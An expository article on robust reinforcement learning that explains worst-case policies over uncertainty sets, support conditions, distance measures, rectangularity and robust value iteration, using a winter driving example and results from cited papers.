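# Robust reinforcement learning against adversarial environment models: worst-case policies, exploration and support constraints

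## Robust policies, wrong models and three meanings of support

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical rewards, usually by trial and error. The program seldom trains where it will be used. Engineers train a robot in a simulator, or fit a model of customer demand to last year's sales, then use the resulting decision rule in a world where the probabilities are somewhat different. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, list healthcare, inventory control and autonomous driving among the fields where gathering experience in the real setting can be difficult, costly or even infeasible, so some mismatch between training and use is hard to avoid.

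Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to prepare for that gap. Practitioners define a set of environments that the program might meet, then look for the decision rule whose worst result across that set is as good as possible.

### A drive home in winter

Researchers usually describe such problems as *Markov decision processes*, a framework that grew out of operations research in the 1950s. A small example has all the parts of this framework.

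A driver is leaving work in winter. Her *state* is where she is and what the car is doing: at the junction outside the office, in a skid, or at home. At the junction she has two *actions*, the valley road and the mountain pass. The valley road takes 35 minutes and always brings her home. The pass takes 20 minutes and brings her home with probability 0.95, but there is sometimes ice near the top, and with probability 0.05 the car begins to skid. In a skid she has two actions. Steering into it lands the car in a snowbank, and digging it out takes 60 minutes. Braking hard lands it in a ditch, and getting towed out takes 200. The *reward* for each action is minus the minutes it takes. The probabilities 0.05 and 0.95 are *transition probabilities*, the chances of each next state given the present state and the action. The "Markov" in the name refers to the assumption that nothing earlier in the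 journey affects them.

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a set of probabilities over the actions. In *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong planned flights around storms, assuming that a fresh weather report arrives about every 15 minutes. They looked for the "best policy" rather than the "best path" because a pilot who learns that a storm has cleared can change course.

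The *value* of a policy in a state is the total reward the driver can expect from there on if she follows the policy. The *action value*, written Q, is the total she can expect if she takes a given action now and follows the policy afterwards. In the skid, Q is −60 for steering and −200 for braking. If she would steer in a skid, Q at the junction is −35 for the valley and −20 + 0.05 × (−60) = −23 for the pass, so she takes the pass.

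This journey has at most two decisions, so its *horizon* is two steps. Controlling a thermostat or running a warehouse has no natural last step, so such problems usually use a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. The total stays finite because, if no single reward exceeds R, the discounted sum cannot exceed R/(1 − γ). The quantity 1/(1 − γ) serves as an effective horizon, which is ten steps when γ is 0.9.

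### The worst model in the set

The choice of the pass depends on the estimated skid probability of 0.05. The *nominal model* consists of the transition probabilities that a planner uses or that are built into a simulator. Suppose the driver's estimate comes from a few mild winters, and she considers any skid probability from 0 to 0.5 plausible. That range is her *uncertainty set*, the collection of models under which she wants to do well. The *robust value* of a policy is its expected total reward under the worst model in the set. For the pass, the worst model has a skid probability of 0.5, which gives −20 + 0.5 × (−60) = −50. The robust value of the valley road is still −35, so the robust policy takes the valley.

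In general form, with π for the policy, P for the model, U for the uncertainty set and H for the horizon, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the randomness inside a system from uncertainty about the system's parameters. The minimum here runs over the parameters alone, while the expectation inside the brackets averages over the randomness. A robust policy can therefore still perform very badly in a single episode, even under an ordinary model.

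The formula also doesn't account for how likely each model is. If the true skid probability is 0.05, the cautious driver wastes 12 minutes on every trip, and if it is 0.5, she saves 15. The two roads break even at 0.25, so her choice depends almost entirely on where she put the upper limit of the set. She takes the valley road if the limit is above 0.25 and the pass if it is below.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, tried to measure how much reward a robust policy gives up on optimal stopping problems, where each step offers a choice between stopping to collect a payment and paying to continue. He generated random systems of 100 or 200 states, estimated their transition probabilities from a long simulated record, and computed robust policies for uncertainty sets of increasing size. With sets at the 95 percent confidence level, the robust policy gave up roughly 15 percent of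 the reward available under the nominal model, but its worst-case reward was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy. He thought the loss was small relative to the gain because the two policies differed in only a few critical states. He called the results, which come from three simulation runs, preliminary. The 15 percent loss is more informative than the worst-case gain, which is expected because the robust policy maximises worst-case reward.

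### What the adversary is for

The minimum in the formula can be read as a move in a game. In Iyengar's description, the decision maker chooses a policy, and an adversary observes it and then picks the model that hurts most. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, call the opponent "nature". They prove that it makes no difference who moves first in their setting, where nature may change the transition probabilities from one step to the next. In the drive home example, if nature announces a skid probability of 0.5 before the driver decides, she still takes the valley and loses 35 minutes.

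In most of this literature, the adversary is a way of stating a guarantee, not a claim that the environment is hostile. If the true model lies in the set, the policy's expected reward is at least its robust value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives this guarantee a statistical form. Its method uses past observations to construct a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability 1 − β, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case performance over that region. With at least that probability, this worst-case performance is a lower bound on the policy's true expected reward.

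The storm-routing work shows why a planner would want such a guarantee. Nilim and colleagues describe the uncertain transition matrix as "acting as an opponent", an approach they took because storm forecasts were poor. Forecasts at the time had a false alarm rate of 0.75 and a detection probability of 0.28. For route planning, the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted a false alarm rate of at most 0.20 and a detection probability of at least 0.80. A planner who took those forecasts at face value would close large parts of the sky that turned out to be clear and leave open others that turned out to be stormy.

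Sometimes the opponent is real. Derman and colleagues give the example of a chess player who has some idea of how her adversary plays and represents it as a set of transition models. They use it to criticize the standard method, which assumes that the adversary chooses separately in each state. This method prepares her for the worst reply in every position, although some of those replies could never occur in the same game, so she plays too cautiously. When Lu and colleagues extend their work to games such as competition over resources, they treat the rival player, who makes moves, separately from the worst-case model of the environment.

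All these adversaries change the dynamics, which determine what happens after an action. Other adversaries leave the dynamics unchanged and alter the agent's observations, so that it appears to be in a different state, or alter the rewards it receives for the same behaviour. A policy that withstands one kind of adversary does not necessarily withstand the others.

### Where the idea came from

In work published between 1939 and 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the *maximin* principle: choose the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. Satia and Lave applied it to long sequences of decisions, modelled as Markov decision processes, in 1973, and Bagnell, Ng and Schneider returned to the problem in 2001. They confined the transition probabilities to a polytope, a region with flat sides. Iyengar objected that this early work did not explain how to build the polytope from data and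 that its methods took at least ten times as much computation as ordinary planning.

Two articles addressed both complaints and established the form of the subject: Iyengar (2005), in *Mathematics of Operations Research*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both were motivated by the errors in transition probabilities estimated from data, to which optimal policies can be very sensitive. Both used statistical confidence regions to define sets of possible transition probabilities, and showed that planning for the worst case in these sets takes little more computation than ordinary planning. Iyengar borrowed part of his theory from economists who study choice under several possible probability distributions at once. He credited Nilim and El Ghaoui with finding the statistical sets first, but argued that they had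 not properly justified the recursion they used to solve the problem.

Nilim and El Ghaoui also report a path-planning example in which the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time, even when they only crudely guessed the level of uncertainty. Its success with a crude guess matters more than the improvement itself, because planners in practice often have nothing better.

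### Three kinds of support

The *support* of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. Robust reinforcement learning involves several distributions, and writers use "support" or a similar term for three different things.

*Policy support* means the actions to which a policy gives positive probability in a state. If a driver in a skid can only brake or steer into it, always braking gives her policy a support of one action, while steering even one time in a hundred gives it full support. Robustness alone does not require full support. Iyengar proved that a planner who knows the uncertainty set loses nothing by choosing a single action in each state, provided the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. The reasons for keeping other actions in the support come from learning, when the planner does not yet know what those actions do.

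*Transition support* means the next states to which a model gives positive probability. Suppose the driver fits her model to trips made in July, and it gives a skid probability zero. Suppose too that roadworks have closed the valley road, so she must take the pass. Under the July model, her journey is worth −20 whether she would steer or brake in a skid, so she has no reason to prefer either. Under a model with a skid probability of 0.5, steering gives −50 and braking gives −120. A *support shift* occurs when the worst model reaches states that the nominal model never or almost never reaches. Whether the uncertainty set includes such models depends on how the planner measures distance between models. Lu and colleagues define an uncertainty set that can include them, which the earlier analyses they cite had ruled out.

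*Data coverage* means how well the collected data represent the states and actions that the robust policy needs. It depends on how often those states and actions appear in the data, so a positive probability of encountering them is not enough. If the chance of a skid on each crossing of a pass is 0.05, a driver who crosses twenty times has more than a one-in-three chance of never skidding, and so of learning nothing about skids.

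Any of these three kinds of support can hold while the other two fail. A driver who tosses a coin for every decision has full policy support, but if she drives only in July, her road never produces a skid and her records contain none. In January the road does produce skids, so transition support is present, but a driver who always brakes out of habit has the narrowest possible policy, and after a few trips she has no useful data either. Suppose this second driver instead drives on July roads and takes lessons on a wet practice track, where an instructor repeatedly forces the car into skids and records what steering and braking do. She then has excellent data about a state that her road model excludes, but her policy is still only to brake.

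The instructor corresponds to what theorists call a *generative model*, which takes any state and action and returns a sample of the next state. Lu and colleagues contrast it with two other sources of experience. One is a fixed dataset collected in advance, which helps if its coverage is good. The other is interaction, where the learner starts each episode at the beginning, acts in the training environment and sees only the states its own actions lead to.

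### Exploration and the order of the work

A learner that depends on interaction has to *explore*, which means taking actions to gain information as well as reward. A driver who believes the valley road is quicker might still try the pass a few times to find out how icy it is. Each trial may make her trip longer, and the difficulty in ordinary reinforcement learning is deciding how much reward to give up for information.

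In the robust problem, a learner may explore and still learn nothing relevant. She most needs to understand the states that the worst model leads to, but her training environment may never reach them. A driver who trains only in July can't practise skidding on ice, however she explores. Lu and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn efficiently in this setting from interaction alone. Exploration also serves a different purpose from robustness. Derman and colleagues point out that a learner can explore well and still have no protection when the dynamics suddenly change.

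In practice, the engineer first chooses the uncertainty set and computes the policy with the best robust value over it. Comparing that policy with the nominal one shows which actions matter only when the nominal model is wrong, such as steering into a skid for a driver with a July model. She then needs data on those actions, from a simulator she can query, existing records or exploration. Further training can still remove the actions from the policy if they rarely produce reward in the training environment, so she needs a way to keep them. If the problem is too large to solve exactly, she may train the policy against an adversary that also learns, and she then has to test the policy in environments that neither was trained in.

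## Choosing the set of environments to guard against

The driver's uncertainty set was a range for a single number, the chance of a skid on the pass. A model of a warehouse or a walking robot has thousands of transition probabilities, too many for anyone to set a sensible range for each by hand. Planners usually include every model within some distance of the nominal one. They then have to choose how to measure that distance, how large to make it, whether the adversary may alter each state's transition probabilities independently of the others, and whether to impose a hard limit or penalize the adversary for each departure from the nominal model.

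### Distances between models

For one state and one action, write q(s′) for the nominal probability of the next state s′, and p(s′) for the probability that the adversary would like to put in its place. The simplest distance is *total variation*:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'}|p(s')-q(s')|$$

The distance is the total probability the adversary shifts from some next states to others. Raising the chance of a skid from 0.05 to 0.20 shifts 0.15 from "home" to "skid", so the distance is 0.15.

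The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* and the *chi-square divergence* weigh each change against the nominal probability:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,q)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{q(s')},\qquad D_{\chi^2}(p,q)=\sum_{s'}\frac{(p(s')-q(s'))^2}{q(s')}$$

Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, build uncertainty sets from all three. The three differ most on rare events, as a shift of 0.15 in the skid probability shows:

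| Skid probability, nominal to adversary's | Total variation | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 0 to 0.15 | 0.15 | infinite | infinite |

A radius defines a set of environments only once the planner has chosen a distance. If the nominal skid probability is 0.05 and the radius is 0.1, the worst-case skid probability is 0.15 under total variation, 0.17 under KL divergence and 0.12 under chi-square divergence.

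A *contamination* set mixes the nominal model with an arbitrary one:

$$\{(1-\rho)\,q+\rho\,u\;:\;u\ \text{any distribution over next states}\}$$

With contamination, the system follows the nominal model with probability 1 − ρ, and otherwise the adversary chooses any next state. This suits a system that the planner understands apart from occasional faults. If ρ is 0.15 and the nominal skid probability is 0.05, the worst skid probability is 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15, or about 0.19. This is slightly lower than the worst case under total variation with the same ρ, because every contaminated model lies within total variation ρ of the nominal one.

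The *Wasserstein distance* also takes into account how far probability moves. The planner defines a distance between states, and moving probability to a nearby state adds less to the total than moving the same amount to a remote one. If a robot should stop at a mark on the floor, a small Wasserstein set contains models in which it often stops a centimetre late and models in which it stops a metre late, but very rarely.

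### Next states that the nominal model rules out

KL and chi-square both divide by the nominal probability q, so the distance is infinite if the adversary gives any probability to a next state that has zero probability under the nominal model. No finite radius allows that change. Under the driver's July model, the pass leads home with certainty. A KL or chi-square set around that model therefore contains only the model itself, and the robust planner makes the same plan as an ordinary planner. Sets of this kind also leave every other deterministic transition unchanged.

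Total variation measures a shift of probability to a new next state the same way as any other shift. With a radius of 0.15, the set around the July model includes a skid probability of 0.15. Contamination and Wasserstein sets can also include new next states.

Unfortunately, "total variation" has two meanings in this literature. KL, chi-square and total variation all belong to a family called *f-divergences*, which share the form

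$$D_f(p,q)=\sum_{s'}q(s')\,f\!\left(\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}\right)$$

with f(t) = t ln t for KL, (t − 1)² for chi-square and ½|t − 1| for total variation. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, use this form and require *absolute continuity*, which means that p may be positive only where q is. Where absolute continuity holds, the f-divergence gives the same number as half the summed absolute difference. But a total variation set with that requirement contains no new next states, so it protects the July driver no better than a KL set does.

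Lu and colleagues point out that all the earlier work they know of on learning efficiently with total variation sets relied on the f-divergence definition. They drop that definition's condition on the next states and prove that the dual formula planners use to find the worst case still holds, so the earlier results carry over. A reader can't always tell from a paper's definition which version it uses. Lu and colleagues list Panaganti and Kalathil's paper among those that used the f-divergence, but it defines total variation as half the summed absolute difference, with no condition on the next states.

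The drawback of admitting new next states is that a total variation adversary puts its share of probability on the worst state in the problem, even if the system could not physically get there. The planner can rule out impossible next states by hand, or use a Wasserstein set, in which moving probability farther uses more of the adversary's budget. Someone who is sure that the nominal model omits no possible next state can instead cap the ratio p(s′)/q(s′), so that no next state becomes more than, say, four times as likely as under the nominal model. Support shift can't arise in such sets, which Lu and colleagues also study.

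### When there is no worst model

Letting the set of possible next states vary can also leave the environment with no optimal choice. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives an example in which the agent makes no decisions. At each step, the system moves to a goal worth 1 with probability p, moves to a dead end worth 0 with probability p², and otherwise stays where it is. The environment chooses p to maximize the value, because the agent is minimizing a cost.

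If p is positive, the system leaves eventually and reaches the goal with probability p/(p + p²), which equals 1/(1 + p). The environment therefore does better with a smaller positive p, with a value of 0.990 at p = 0.01 and 0.999 at p = 0.001. At p = 0, however, the system never leaves and the value is 0. Every positive p is worse for the environment than any smaller positive p, so the environment has no optimal policy.

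The *constant-support condition* excludes such cases by requiring all the models in the set for a given state and action to allow exactly the same next states. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that if the sets also include their boundaries, the agent and the environment both have optimal policies that use no memory or randomness.

The difficulty arises for undiscounted totals and long-run averages. With a discount factor below 1, a goal that the system reaches after a million steps is worth almost nothing, so the value falls smoothly to 0 as p approaches 0. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that a discounted problem has an optimal policy whatever the uncertainty set, although that policy may have to depend on the past. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that optimal policies for undiscounted total reward exist even without constant support if the uncertainty set has flat sides, as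 total variation sets do.

They consider the condition realistic when an engineer knows which transitions exist and doubts only their probabilities, and they add that KL sets always satisfy it. That is only partly true, because KL sets exclude models that add next states to the nominal model but not models that remove them. Removing a skid that has nominal probability 0.05 gives a KL divergence of −ln 0.95, about 0.05, so a KL set with a larger radius contains models without skids. The condition does not help the driver with a July model, because a set that contains that model and satisfies the condition has no models with skids.

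### Which changes may happen together

So far the adversary has altered the outcome of one action in one state. In a whole problem, the planner also has to decide which alterations can occur together. Suppose a single snowplough clears either the pass or the valley road each evening, and the driver doesn't know which. Suppose also that each road takes 30 minutes when clear, and that on an uncleared road she gets stuck and loses another 30.

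In a *state-action rectangular* set, the adversary chooses separately for every state-action pair. It can therefore leave both roads uncleared, even though the plough always clears one, and the driver faces 60 minutes on either road. In a *state-wise* or *s-rectangular* set, the adversary still chooses separately for each state but makes one joint choice for all the actions there, so it has to send the plough down one of the roads. If the driver always takes the pass, the adversary clears the valley and she still needs 60 minutes. If she tosses a coin, her expected time is 45 minutes wherever the plough goes.

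The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes a state-action adversary as picking the transition probabilities after it sees the action, and a state-wise adversary as picking them before. State-wise sets therefore generally give less cautious policies. With these sets, choosing actions at random can also be strictly better than any fixed choice, so Iyengar's result that a single action per state is enough does not apply.

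Memory can also help. If the plough keeps to one road all winter, the driver can choose a road at random on the first evening, learn which one is clear, and take that road from then on. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* works through a similar problem in which one of two actions leads to a reward of 1, the other leads to nothing, and the adversary fixes at the start which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory has a robust value of about 2.4, and a policy that learns from the first outcome has about 4.3. The advantage disappears if the adversary may also choose a fifty-fifty mixture of the two models, because the policy then can't use the first outcome to predict later ones.

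A *non-rectangular* set links the transitions in different states. Panaganti and Kalathil list friction, mass, sensor noise and action delays among the simulator settings that may differ from the real robot's, and a single wrong friction value can change the transitions in every state. On the driver's route, a hard frost ices the pass but firms up the muddy farm track beyond it, and a thaw does the reverse. An adversary choosing from a rectangular set can freeze the pass and thaw the track on the same evening, so the planner is overcautious, like the chess player who prepares for incompatible replies.

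Planners accept this extra caution because it makes the problem solvable. With a rectangular set, they can find the worst transitions in each state from the values of the states that follow, without considering the adversary's choices elsewhere. When states share a temperature, the worst temperature depends on how often the driver reaches each state, and therefore on the whole journey. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the loss of this recursion, which leaves no update that steadily brings the values of all states closer to the correct ones. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, only state-action and state-wise sets permit this recursion.

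Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy can be hard, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves. In its proof, a traveller moves at random along the roads between n towns and earns 1 whenever she is in her home town. She makes no decisions. The adversary sets the probability of each move, but the probabilities of the moves into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the moves out of it, so its choices at different towns are linked. Under this rule, her average time to return home is at most n steps. To minimise her reward, the adversary could at best make her return after exactly n steps every time, which would give her a discounted total of 1/(1 − γⁿ).

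It can achieve that only if some tour visits every town once and returns to the start. A fast way to compute the worst case could therefore be used to decide quickly whether such a tour exists, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that. Computer scientists call problems at least this difficult *NP-hard*.

### A limit or a price

A set has an edge. If the driver's limit is a skid probability of 0.20, she prepares fully for 0.199 and not at all for 0.201. He and colleagues also analyse an alternative in which the adversary may choose any model but pays for its distance from the nominal model P°:

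$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\,D\big(P_t(\cdot|s_t,a_t),\,P^{\circ}_t(\cdot|s_t,a_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

The adversary tries to minimize the total, and the penalty increases it, so a high β keeps the adversary close to the nominal model and a low β lets it move further from it. An example is the driver who steers into a skid, with the original travel times, a nominal skid probability of 0.05 and a KL penalty. If β is 60, the adversary raises the skid probability to about 0.13 and the pass scores −24.9, which is better than the valley's −35. If β is 15, the adversary raises the probability to 0.74 and the pass scores −39.5, so the valley is the better route.

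These scores include the penalty, so they aren't expected travel times, but they still provide a guarantee. Under any model, the policy's expected reward is at least its score minus β times that model's expected total distance from the nominal one. This guarantee weakens gradually as the real environment moves away from the nominal model, whereas a hard limit gives a full guarantee inside the set and none outside it. According to He and colleagues, researchers introduced the penalty mainly to avoid the constrained optimisation that a hard limit requires. The penalty doesn't change which next states are possible, because a KL or chi-square penalty on a next state that the nominal model rules out is infinite for every positive β.

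### Setting the radius

When the doubt comes from limited data, the planner can work out a radius from the number of observations. Russel, Gu and Petrik (2019), in *Robust Exploration with Tight Bayesian Plausibility Sets*, give the usual formula. They use it for exploration, where the learner plans for the best model in the set, but a robust planner can use the same set and plan for the worst. For a problem with S states and A actions, and records that contain n trials of an action in a state, the bound is

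$$\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\bar p(s')|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{S A\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

where p̄ stands for the observed frequencies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true transition probabilities satisfy it for every state and action. The left side is twice the total variation distance.

Because of the factor 2^S, the formula needs a lot of data to give a useful bound. In a problem with 1,000 states and two actions, 100 trials of each action in each state give a bound of 3.75 at 95 percent confidence. Two distributions cannot differ by more than 2 on this scale, so the set contains every possible model. Reducing the total variation radius to 0.1 would take about 35,000 trials of each action in each state. Russel and colleagues call the approach "practically useless in general".

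They prefer a Bayesian radius. A Bayesian planner starts with a *prior*, a distribution over possible models that expresses her beliefs before seeing the data, and updates it to a *posterior*. She then chooses the smallest radius for which the posterior probability that the true model lies outside the set is below δ. Suppose the driver's prior is equivalent to twenty crossings of the pass with one skid, and she then makes twenty real crossings and skids three times. Adding the counts gives a posterior mean skid probability of 4/40, or 0.1. For δ = 0.05 the total variation radius is about 0.09, so the worst skid probability is about 0.19. This is below the break-even point of 0.25, so she takes the pass.

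If she applies the formula for trial counts to the same twenty real crossings, counting only the two possible outcomes of this one action, the observed skid frequency is 0.15 and the radius is 0.33. The worst skid probability is then 0.48, so she takes the valley, the opposite of her decision under the Bayesian method. Part of the difference comes from the prior, which supplies half of the Bayesian evidence and may be wrong. Russel and colleagues also warn that the two guarantees are hard to compare, because the Bayesian one holds given this particular dataset and the other describes how the method performs across datasets.

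Derman and colleagues rebuild a Bayesian set as observations arrive, so that it can track a changing environment. They keep the radius fixed because finding the smallest radius again after each update would take too much computation. New data therefore move the set's centre but don't shrink the set.

A radius based only on sampling error does not account for differences between training and deployment conditions. If the driver records ten thousand crossings in July, her radius shrinks to almost nothing around a skid probability of zero, but the guarantee applies only to July. To cover January, she needs a radius based on what she knows about roads.

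Panaganti and Kalathil treat the radius as a design parameter and note that it can differ from one state and action to the next. Varying it can change which road is better. With a total variation radius of 0.3 on both roads, the adversary can put ice in the valley as well, and the robust values are −53 for the valley and −41 for the pass. If she knows that the valley never freezes and sets its radius to 0, its value returns to −35 and she should take it.

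In some systems an engineer can translate a tolerance directly into a radius. Lu and colleagues do this for inventory control, where the uncertain quantity is customer demand. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks that up to a tenth of the probability in her demand forecast might shift. Tomorrow's stock depends only on today's stock, the order and the demand, so this shift moves at most a tenth of the probability over tomorrow's stock, and a radius of 0.1 is enough. The set is somewhat too large, since it also contains changes in stock that no pattern of demand could produce.

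A result by Lu and colleagues explains why a very large radius makes policies overcautious. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the total variation radius is ρ everywhere, the robust values of the best and worst states differ by at most 1/ρ. This is because the adversary can send the system to the worst state with probability ρ at each step, so an advantage lasts about 1/ρ steps on average. A planner can still work towards something a hundred steps away when the radius is 0.01, but has little reason to look more than two steps ahead when it is 0.5. At a radius of 1, the set contains every model, and the planner can only maximize the immediate reward.

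Too small a radius is harder to notice, because the robust value improves as the set shrinks and the adversary has fewer models to choose from. But the real environment is also less likely to lie in a smaller set. If the driver puts a KL set around her July model, the worst-case expected time over the pass is 20 minutes at any radius, but that guarantee does not hold in January.

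## Computing the policy with the best worst case

After choosing a nominal model, a distance and a radius, the planner still has to find the robust policy. She can't test every policy against every model, because even ten states with two actions each give 1,024 policies that choose a single action per state, and most uncertainty sets contain infinitely many models. Rectangularity makes the search manageable by letting her work backwards from the end, one step at a time.

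### The robust Bellman equation

In ordinary planning, the *Bellman equation* expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The robust version adds a minimum. Write 𝒫(s,a) for the set of transition probabilities that the adversary may use for action a in state s, and V_h(s) for the best robust value that any policy can achieve from state s at step h. Then

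$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{h+1}(s'),\qquad V_h(s)=\max_a Q_h(s,a)$$

with V = 0 after the last step H. The planner computes the values for step H, then for step H − 1, and so on back to the start.

To see why this works, suppose the worst-case value of every state at step h + 1 is already known. At step h, the adversary chooses p for the current state and action, and it also controls what happens later. Because probabilities are never negative, lowering the value of a later state can't raise the total. With a state-action rectangular set, the choice of p doesn't restrict the later choices, so the adversary can reduce every later state to its worst value and, separately, pick the p that puts the most weight on the worst of them. One minimum over whole models therefore becomes a series of small minima, one for each state, action and step.

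The argument fails when the set links different states, as the frost linked the pass and the farm track. The equation's answer is then at or below the true robust value, so it is a safe but possibly very pessimistic estimate.

The adversary uses its full radius at every step, so small errors can accumulate. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) describes an agent that can go right for an immediate reward of 1 or left along a chain of states to a reward worth 1.01 after discounting. Under the nominal model the chain never fails, so left is slightly better. If the chain has 99 links, a total variation radius of 0.01 lets the adversary make each link fail with probability 0.01, and going left is then worth only 1.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37.

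Discounted problems have no last step to start from, and the same V appears on both sides:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big\}$$

Iyengar proved that exactly one V satisfies this equation. Here too, the adversary may choose new transition probabilities at every step. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) calls this the *dynamic* model of uncertainty. In the *static* model, the adversary must keep one set of transition probabilities throughout. With state-action rectangular sets and policies that depend only on the current state, the two models give the same robust value, because whenever the process returns to a state, the adversary faces the same future as before and can repeat its earlier choice.

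### Robust value iteration

The usual way to solve the discounted equation is to start with a guess and correct it repeatedly:

1. Set V(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For every state and action, find the allowed transition probabilities with the lowest expected V, multiply that expectation by γ, and add the reward. This gives Q(s,a).
3. Replace V(s) by the largest Q(s,a) in each state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the largest change in V is below a chosen tolerance.
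5. In each state, choose the action with the largest Q(s,a).

Each calculation of a Q(s,a) is a *backup*, and one pass over all states is a *sweep*.

Consider a print shop with one press. At full speed, the press earns 10 a day and breaks down overnight with probability 0.1. At half speed, it earns 8 and never breaks down. A broken press earns nothing, and a mechanic repairs it by the next day with probability 0.5. The owner uses a total variation radius of 0.1 for breakdowns at full speed and for repairs, so the worst probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. With γ = 0.9, the sweeps go as follows:

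| Sweep | Q, full speed | Q, half speed | V, working | V, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 8.1 |
| Limit | 78.9 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 62.6 |

In the first sweep every next state is worth zero, so the adversary cannot lower the value. Half speed becomes the better choice at the third sweep, when a working press is worth enough more than a broken one that the higher breakdown risk at full speed outweighs the extra 2 a day. Under the nominal model, running at full speed is worth 85.9, and the owner would never slow down.

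The procedure converges because every sweep shrinks the error. Suppose two estimates of V differ by at most d in any state. Their expected values then differ by at most d under any transition probabilities, so their worst expected values do too. Choosing the best action can't widen the gap, and the discount multiplies it by γ. One of the two estimates can be the true solution, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing the error a thousandfold therefore takes at most 66 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and 688 when it is 0.99. The same reasoning gives a stopping rule. After a sweep whose largest change is c, the error is at most cγ/(1 − γ), or 9c when γ is 0.9.

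This argument covers the number of sweeps but not the work in each one. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats these as complementary questions and notes that proving convergence for a broad class of sets doesn't provide an efficient way to carry out each minimisation. For total variation sets the minimisation is easy, because the planner only has to sort the next states by value and move probability ρ from the most valuable to the least valuable. A general set with flat sides requires solving a *linear program*, which minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that the number of operations in either kind of backup is at most polynomial in the number of states and the size of the set's description. Their software solved models with a million states in under a minute.

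State-wise sets take more work because the planner can't treat the actions in a state one at a time. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) presents specialised methods for them. For sets based on the summed absolute difference, these methods computed a single backup roughly 10 to 430 times faster than the commercial solver CPLEX, and at least 10 times faster than two other commercial solvers.

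Without a discount, the error may not shrink at all. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe an agent that can move between two states for no reward, or leave one of them for a reward of 1. If the planner starts with an estimate of 5 for both states, moving back and forth appears to be worth 5, and further sweeps never correct the mistake. An estimate that starts at zero rises to the right answer, but a small change from one sweep to the next no longer shows that it is close. They fix this by merging such loops into a single state, then running a lower and an upper estimate together until they nearly meet. This relies on the constant-support condition, since otherwise the adversary could change which loops exist.

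### Replacing the search over models with a search over one number

The inner minimum ranges over every allowed distribution, which may have thousands of entries. *Duality* replaces it with an equivalent maximum over a single number. For a total variation set with radius ρ, Lu and colleagues prove that

$$\min_{p:\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_p[V]=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\mathbb E_q\big[(\eta-V)_+\big]-\rho\,\big(\eta-\min_{s}V(s)\big)_+\Big\}$$

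where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and η runs from 0 to the largest possible value.

The right side can't exceed the left because every cut-off η gives a lower bound on the worst case. A next state's value V is at least η minus its shortfall (η − V)₊, so the expected value is at least η minus the expected shortfall. Moving probability ρ can raise the expected shortfall by at most ρ times the largest shortfall, which is the last term. By the theorem, the largest of these lower bounds equals the worst case.

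Suppose a backup has three next states, worth 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The nominal mean is 7 + 1.2 + 0 = 8.2. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary moves a probability of 0.1 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the mean falls to 6 + 1.2 + 0 = 7.2.

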